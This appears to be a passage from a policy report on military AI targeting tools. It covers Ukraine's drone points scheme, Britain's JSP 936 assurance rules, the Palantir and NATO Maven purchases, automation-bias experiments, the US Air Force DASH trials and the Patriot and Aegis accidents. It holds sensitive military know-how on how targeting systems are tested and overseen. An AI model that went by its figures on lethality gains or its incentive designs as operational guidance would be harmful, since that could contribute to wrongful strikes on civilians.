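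The objection has been weaker since early 2026, when the ministry added Mission Control, a module that replaced paper reports, to Delta. The ministry says crews use it to record every mission, including what did not work and which equipment they lost. By the summer they were submitting more than 230,000 reports a week, compared with about 47,000 confirmed hits a week in June. Dividing hits by reports would not give a hit rate, because many reports concern reconnaissance or supplies. The ministry should now be able to calculate real hit rates for each drone and unit, but so far it has published the cost of a hit instead.

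Mission Control can't record a mistake that nobody notices. If a crew destroys a farmer's van believing it is military, the report will list an enemy vehicle and both videos will confirm the hit. The Washington Post described one pair of videos that show a soldier seeing the drone, throwing his hands above his head and starting to run, and then show his body in the field. The videos establish that the drone killed him, but not whether he was trying to surrender. Public descriptions of the checks mention only confirming the hit.

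Andreasen strongly supports combat testing, but he also sees a need for other kinds of tests and wants American units to practise with decoys, outdated tracks and conflicting classifications.

Units also differ too much for simple comparisons between drones. In May the Security Service's Special Operations Centre "A" earned 11% of all the points awarded, although hundreds of units take part. The New York Times found that Schmidt's team seemed to have chosen some of the best-managed units for its trials. If good crews hit 70% of their targets and weak crews 30%, whichever drone they fly, a drone used by good crews in 80% of its attacks will show a 62% hit rate. An identical drone used by good crews in only 20% of its attacks will show 38%. An officer in a unit that flies the Hornet told The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) that better tactics, experience and intelligence mattered as well as the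 drone.

The points influence what crews attack, as intended. Shevko reported that when infantrymen were worth only three points, some crews chased armoured vehicles and ignored soldiers who were getting dangerously close. Officials then raised the reward. Fedorov said in 2026 that giving more points for personnel had "paid off" (The Kyiv Independent (2026)). But the points can also lead crews to attack in more doubtful cases, because holding fire earns nothing. The published rules don't mention losing points for hitting the wrong target.

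Some units also withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet sectors, according to Shevko. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blamed a minority of selfish commanders rather than the scheme. Even if he is right that most units cooperate, any sighting a unit withholds is missing from other units' maps, and perhaps from the training data.

The rewards also make trends hard to interpret. Confirmed hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Better tools may explain some of the increase, but Mission Control was spreading through the forces in the same months, and crews may have reported more of what they hit.

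The ministry could learn much more from the war with little extra effort. When the signal is good, it could have crews choose at random between pixel lock and manual control. This would give a fair comparison within a few weeks. A separate team that has no points at stake could review a random sample of confirmed hits to check who or what the drone struck.

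## Britain and NATO: buying targeting software under published assurance rules

Britain has a written directive on the evidence a military AI project needs before anyone uses its product, whereas Ukrainian crews mostly learn what a tool can do by using it against the enemy. The British directive is broader than US Directive 3000.09 because it covers advisory targeting software as well as weapons. But the government's report on compliance gives no results for any particular system. NATO bought its version of MSS in six months and planned the first real test for after its staff had started using it.

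### What JSP 936 requires

Britain's rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They cover software such as detectors for intelligence and surveillance, and tools that propose courses of action.

The army, navy, air force and other large defence organisations must each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each organisation's board sends the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, a yearly statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check. When a tool moves from its developers to an operational command, the senior officer there must understand and accept the risk. Projects must set out where people control a system and who is ultimately accountable for its use. This requirement is more specific than a general promise of human control, but it doesn't require a person to approve every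 strike.

Each use of AI gets one of five risk ratings. The organisation itself can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Uses rated major need ministry-level approval, for example from the ministry's investment committee, and those rated severe or critical go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The approval level depends on the *residual* risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This assumption is a serious weakness for targeting tools, because their main safeguard is usually a human reviewer. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If the project team assumes that reviewers catch 95% of the errors, five wrong targets remain. If reviewers actually catch 60%, 40 remain. Overestimating reviewers could therefore lower the risk rating and let a more junior body approve the tool. The ministry could prevent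 this by letting projects count human review as a safeguard only after measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

Before use, developers must define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, known as its *operational design domain*. They must show that it performs acceptably throughout that domain, including at its edges, and behaves safely outside it. They must also keep separate data for an independent check and involve users in testing, including after updates. The directive requires confidence in proportion to the risk but sets no minimum scores.

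After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones, because a model that learns from new examples can get worse at what it did before. For example, a detector retrained on tanks in snow might start missing tanks in sand. Commands must also monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". If a system behaves outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until someone has reviewed it.

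In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. Two of the provisions closest to target vetting are only recommendations. When AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information and where they came from. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check its output. The first recommendation could have helped in a case like Minab, where the evidence against striking the target was outside the target record.

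The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and says that teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, but no revised edition appears to be public. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for developers of defence AI, says the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public. Outsiders therefore know the five ratings but not the detailed criteria for assigning them.

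### ASGARD and the digital targeting web

ASGARD, the British Army's targeting network, will be hard to keep within these rules because it has so many suppliers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that a £900 million framework has put 26 suppliers under contract to provide AI decision support for ASGARD. Half of them are small or medium-sized British firms. A framework normally sets the terms for later orders, so the £900 million is probably a maximum.

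The government also announced plans for a *digital targeting web* in its 2025 Strategic Defence Review. DSEI Gateway News' *UK announces GBP1.5bn partnership with Palantir* (2025) treats the web and ASGARD as the same thing, but CSIS describes ASGARD as an army programme, so the web is probably the wider plan.

JSP 936 covers ASGARD's decision support tools, and the ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to strikes. The army tried the network in Estonia in 2025, but the results apply only to the conditions there and the versions it used. If all 26 suppliers updated their products every three months, the army would receive two updates a week. JSP 936 would require a check of old and new abilities for each update that changed a model.

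The ministry should assess gains in speed or lethality separately from errors. Under JSP 936, a project may argue that its AI is acceptable because the risk is no greater than with the method it replaces. Before accepting that argument, the ministry should compare errors per day as well as errors per target. Suppose a headquarters used to approve 20 targets a day, 5% of them wrongly, and with a faster network approves 200, 3% of them wrongly. The error rate falls, but wrong approvals rise from one a day to six.

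### Compliance in the first year

The Ministry of Defence described its progress in *Laying the Groundwork* in October 2025. Seventeen organisations had appointed senior officers, and over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. But the ministry called its implementation "at a formative stage". In their statements, the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Work to turn the policy into instructions for particular uses was unfinished.

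The ministry also said that the senior officers do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. Their yearly statements can therefore confirm that an organisation has the right procedures without showing that reviewers using ASGARD catch false targets. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it published neither the individual statements nor a list of systems, which outsiders would need to check that conclusion. It also promised to act on the report's recommendations, but the published version has no section listing them.

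In a more critical independent assessment, CSIS found that the duty to monitor AI after delivery had not become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or model weights. Ministry staff can't easily repeat a supplier's tests if the contract gives the ministry no access to the supplier's test data. CSIS also cites a 2025 inquiry by Parliament's Defence Committee, which found that AI experts had limited influence on buying decisions. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also examines the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936, but it is based on interpreting the requirements, not on inspecting systems in use.

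Since April 2026 the ministry has had a faster, three-month route for buying software and AI. CSIS compares this with a previous average of six and a half years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. That average presumably includes ships and aircraft, so the gain for software may be smaller than it looks.

The ministry has also launched the AI Model Arena, where it tests models in realistic missions and against hostile inputs before buying them. CSIS wants to make this pilot permanent and use its results as a baseline for monitoring after delivery. It also proposes quicker approval for routine updates, such as retraining a model on new data from the same conditions, because full testing could delay urgent fixes. But even routine retraining can make a model lose abilities it learned earlier, so the choice of approval route should depend on how many of the model's outputs change,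 not on why the supplier retrained it.

Much of the evidence on individual systems is probably secret. The public record shows that the ministry has assigned responsibility and that, by its own account, it was short of qualified people in late 2025, but not whether ASGARD meets the standard, because the tests are unpublished. Each year, the ministry could safely publish the numbers of systems with each risk rating, requirements that projects have set aside, and systems that commanders have withdrawn.

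### Palantir's British contracts

In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop military AI, including kill-chain tools that would form part of the digital targeting web. According to the announcement, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, the partnership will identify opportunities that "could be worth up to £750 million over the next five years", though reports often treat that figure as the value of a contract.

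Three months later, the Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025) gave a firmer figure. The ministry intended to give Palantir a three-year agreement worth £240.6 million, starting in April 2026. This is more than three times the value of the earlier agreement reported in ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*. The notice doesn't state whether the new agreement counts towards the £750 million.

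The ministry chose Palantir for the £240.6 million agreement without a competition. It argued that the ministry's data analytics run on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. It said a new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture, get security approval for the new system and retrain staff. The ministry also feared disrupting current operations and losing compatibility with allies' Palantir systems. These reasons do not explain how the government chose Palantir for the wider partnership.

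Switching suppliers does have costs, but they will probably be higher in 2029, when the ministry could make the same argument again. During the contract, the ministry could have another firm rebuild one small function to learn how long switching takes and what it costs, which would make a future competition more realistic. The government also has reason to try this because, according to CSIS, it told departments in March 2026 to prioritise British AI suppliers.

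### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO's version of MSS is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. Commanders and their staff are to use it to combine intelligence, plan operations and work on targets. NCIA, the alliance's technology agency, said in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement. Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. The price is not public, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

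| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | NATO and Palantir finalise the purchase |
| May 2025 | Staff first use the system in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence |
| August 2025 | More than 100 people take part in training at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway |
| Later in 2025 | Steadfast Duel, the exercise planned as the first real test |
| 22 June 2026 | The system reaches "full technical operational capability" |

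A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. This is a reasonable argument for buying quickly, but it includes no measure of errors. Another official said NATO would demonstrate Maven at a 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it there alongside other systems. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025) reports that Colonel Arnel David, the head of SHAPE's Maven team, described Steadfast Duel as the command's "first real test of the new technology".

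The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports extensive testing in several exercises but gives no error rates. It names only two functions from the 2026 exercise, automated scripting and the opposing force's responses. Both help organisers run an exercise, so testing them provides no evidence about targeting errors.

The June milestone meant that the system met all of the command's requirements. The published statements don't include those requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned wrong targets. NATO's security board had separately cleared the system for the alliance's classified network, but security clearance is about protecting information and does not certify that a detector's labels are correct.

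After the milestone, NATO still had to extend the system to all the subordinate headquarters. Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley, a deputy commander, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Morley also urged care about how data enter and leave the system.

### Shared data and different laws

Colonel David says that NATO owns the system and keeps its data on its own servers in its own data centres (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). This should protect NATO's records if it falls out with the supplier, Palantir, though it presumably still depends on the company for the underlying software. The system also follows NATO standards for attaching security labels to data, which let software control who sees each item. The labels make sharing safer, but they can also prevent an officer reviewing a target record from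 seeing a report that contradicts it.

The allies do not all apply the same law to a target. Britain, for example, has joined Additional Protocol I, while the United States has not. NATO's announcements about the system don't explain how it handles such differences. Under JSP 936, Britain applies its own legal and ethical rules to AI it uses abroad, and a senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. It is less clear how this works when British officers at a NATO headquarters use software that the alliance bought. Each target record could show which country validated the target, under which rules and on what date. Otherwise an officer might take another country's approval as sufficient.

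The allies are also choosing different software. Poland has signed its own contract for MSS, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). But *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that France is developing its own platform, the Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years, and Germany's shortlist excludes Palantir. A person familiar with the German plans said the candidates would not match Palantir's capabilities but should provide about 80% of what Germany needs within a year.

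If these plans succeed, NATO's headquarters will receive targeting data from several national systems. Analysts using different software may notice each other's mistakes, but a correction can get lost between systems, as the analyst's note about Minab did. NATO could test for this in its next exercise by adding corrections to national records and counting how many reach the people who approve targets.

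## Experiments on how operators use AI advice

Britain, NATO and the United States all count on people to reject wrong AI recommendations, but few experiments have measured how often people do so. In the most relevant one, US Army cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of the same age. But the cadets were identifying aircraft in a short survey, not reviewing targets at the end of a night shift. The US Air Force has run more realistic trials with serving staff. It has published how fast the software made plans, but not how many of the software's mistakes people caught.

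### Too much trust and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a furniture warehouse that the software labels a missile store. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher that the software did not mark.

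The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. A measure against one can worsen the other, because more suspicious reviewers will probably reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones. A high approval rate doesn't prove automation bias. An officer who approves 99 of 100 targets is doing well if 99 are valid and badly if only 80 are, so researchers need test cases with known answers.

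### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or wholly hidden.

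In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training, and they chose at random whether its advice was right. The combinations of these three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

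People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If half the advice was wrong, it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds, so people changed their answers in nearly half of all disagreements. This was not necessarily bias, because someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

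Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person on how much they knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after getting AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to trust it too much, while those who know more have a better idea of its limits.

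Their explanation is plausible, but the curve shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so, so the drop to 16% could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Another result favours better judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice was higher for those with more AI background, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

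Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by about two percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by three or four. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time.

### From the public to West Point

A later experiment suggests that the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft respond differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no obvious reason why they would, and had defended their use of the public on that basis. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

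The main comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a printed guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The totals of 516 and 1,592 seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

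Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This result is doubtful. For the cadets, it is based on 229 "rejections" in 516 rounds. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520, so the 516 must include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet and keeping the answer wasn't a rejection. Cadets had been right in 77% of practice rounds, and if they did about as well in the test, most of the 229 were cases of agreement.

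It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They were much better at the task than the public, who were right in only 52% of practice rounds. They had studied AI and military decision-making, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background but can't separate the effect of military training from the effects of time or motivation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge they haven't proved that training made the difference.

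The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's description than the public did, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested. Trusting an accurate description makes sense, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets' extra trust did not improve their answers. Officers who hear that a targeting tool has passed rigorous tests could make the same mistake if the tests never measured how often it picks the wrong targets.

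Experiments on members of the public probably overstate how easily professionals accept bad advice in a short test. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find the bias used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging.

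But professionals could rely on software more in real targeting work than the cadets did in the experiment. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, while a targeting officer usually sees the software's label first. About half the advice the cadets got was wrong, whereas good targeting software is right most of the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a targeting cell would let through after weeks of nearly perfect recommendations.

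The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among users of AI in pathology, describes earlier experiments in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time, and others in which they relied on it less. One possible reason is that people in a hurry do whatever is quickest. If so, time pressure should lead to more approvals where rejecting a target takes extra work.

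### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Companies and Air Force programmers write AI tools for one part of battle planning, and serving battle managers try them in simulations. In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in a related trial called MASH.

| Trial | Task | People without AI | With AI tools, or software alone |
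|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Respond to problems in a combat scenario | Time not published | Decisions seven times faster; errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for known targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds; some unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draw up whole plans of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |
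| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose weapons and draw up plans | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's account |

In DASH-1, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the AI run came second.

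The machines in DASH-2 produced plans quickly, but not all of their options would have worked, according to Major General Robert Claude, who helps to run the programme. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon for a target without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder for a reviewer to catch than absurd ones.

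The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It put the software's accuracy on par with people's and reported that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with Claude's remarks, because people make unworkable plans too. But two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad options. No battle manager could check every option, so the choice of plan would depend heavily on how the software ranked them.

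In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's results, including the 97% and 48% in the table. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and its published accounts omit the number of plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

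The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. The company behind the best tool had carefully converted all of this material into a form its software could read. The 97% is the best result among several tools, while the 48% describes human performance in general. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

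The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand through events such as airfield closures. It is therefore weak evidence that programmers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described two months after DASH-2.

It is also unclear from the trial how well people review machine plans. The participants produced workable plans only about half the time, so they might have struggled to spot a subtle flaw in a plan they hadn't made. Checking a plan may be easier than making one, but nobody appears to have published how many of the software's bad plans the participants accepted. One participant called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people corrected at least some of it.

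Later results don't fill this gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that analysis of the MASH data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH trial in 2026, in which researchers studied operators' workload and timed the steps of their work, but it gives no error rates.

### Patriot and Aegis

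Two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, show how training and settings affect reliance on a machine. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify a threat and fire at it without a person's approval. Although they are weapons rather than advisory tools, they can also leave the decision to an operator.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of combat, while there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

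Patriot crews were badly prepared to notice such mistakes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the Army nevertheless cut crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's written guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training emphasised routine drills over judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrongly identified target.

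The loss of the F-18 shows that a human check gives little protection if the reviewer can approve an attack without realising it. After the Tornado incident, the Army kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take another look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but in automatic mode that order caused the system to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

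Afterwards, the Army added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers this an improvement but says the Army did not substantially lengthen training. The Air Force began requiring batteries to get its permission before firing, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for asking permission to be practical.

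The Navy has tended to favour human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned that its identification equipment could fail. Yet in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported it as a descending military one.

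These cases don't show which approach is safer, because the two services worked in different settings and nobody has compared their error rates. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains both the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents differently, tracing them to how the military bought and developed the software, including poor contact between users and contractors. The explanations can both be true, since better contact might have produced a display on which "ready" clearly meant "fire".

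### Measuring the errors that reviewers catch

A test with planted false targets should count how many correct recommendations reviewers reject, as well as how many wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

The planted errors should include stale records and invented facts as well as mislabelled objects. Testers should also remove some correct alerts to measure errors of omission, which the aircraft experiments did not cover. For each error, they should note whether the reviewer could have found contrary evidence with the tools available. If reviewers miss an error they could have checked, the cause may be automation bias, but if they could not have checked it, the buyer needs to improve the data or the display.

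Testers should then run the same cases with people alone, with software alone and with both together. If the software is right in a share *a* of cases, and reviewers reject a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *j* of its right ones, then

share of correct decisions = *a*(1 − *j*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose the software is right about 970 of 1,000 targets, as in the best DASH-3 result, and reviewers reject 18 of the 30 wrong targets but also 97 of the right ones. The review cuts wrong approvals from 30 to 12, but it also lowers the share of correct decisions from 97% to about 89%. This is a good trade for most fixed targets, because a commander can recheck a rejected target and strike it later, but possibly a bad one for missile defence. Testers should therefore report wrong approvals and wrong rejections as well as overall accuracy.

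Testers should vary time and workload separately, because ten minutes per target is less useful to an officer who is also answering three radios. Such a test is feasible. To reliably distinguish reviewers who catch 80% of errors from those who catch 60%, testers need about 80 planted errors for each combination of time and workload. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each combination requires 800 recommendations, which ten reviewers could finish in four hours at three minutes per recommendation. Testers should plan for somewhat more, because one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

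Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The changes to Patriot training suggest that this is slightly overstated. But a buyer can demand a different display much more easily before signing the contract, so the test should take place before then.

### Remedies for weak review

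Showing the date of each source takes little effort and gives reviewers a reason to doubt an old record. No published experiment seems to have tested whether it helps targeting staff, and evidence from cars suggests that people can ignore such information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had ignored several alerts. Tesla later added more prominent warnings to two million cars, but regulators opened a new investigation four months afterwards. Commanders also reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. For targets near civilians, software could instead block approval of any record past a certain age until someone rechecks it.

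Explanations do not reliably prevent misplaced trust in AI advice. In DASH-2, tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), but that confidence helps only if the ranking is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently. A targeting program could do this by asking reviewers to classify a building from its image before they see the software's label, at least for a random sample of targets.

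Another way to make people verify AI advice is to require a second source. It has to be independent of the first, so a summary that a language model wrote from the same record would not count. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct information, so the rule would work better if a different person interpreted the second source without knowing the first conclusion. The rule suits fixed targets such as buildings, but operators facing an incoming missile have no time for it.

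A limit on approvals per hour directly addresses workload, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed and gives no basis for choosing a number. A test with planted errors would provide one. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors when they handle 10 recommendations an hour but only 60% when they handle 30. In ten hours, each reviewer would approve one wrong target at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one. Keeping the slower pace without reducing output would take three times as many reviewers. The extra time would help only if reviewers spent it examining the evidence, a step missing from the 20-second reviews an Israeli officer described.
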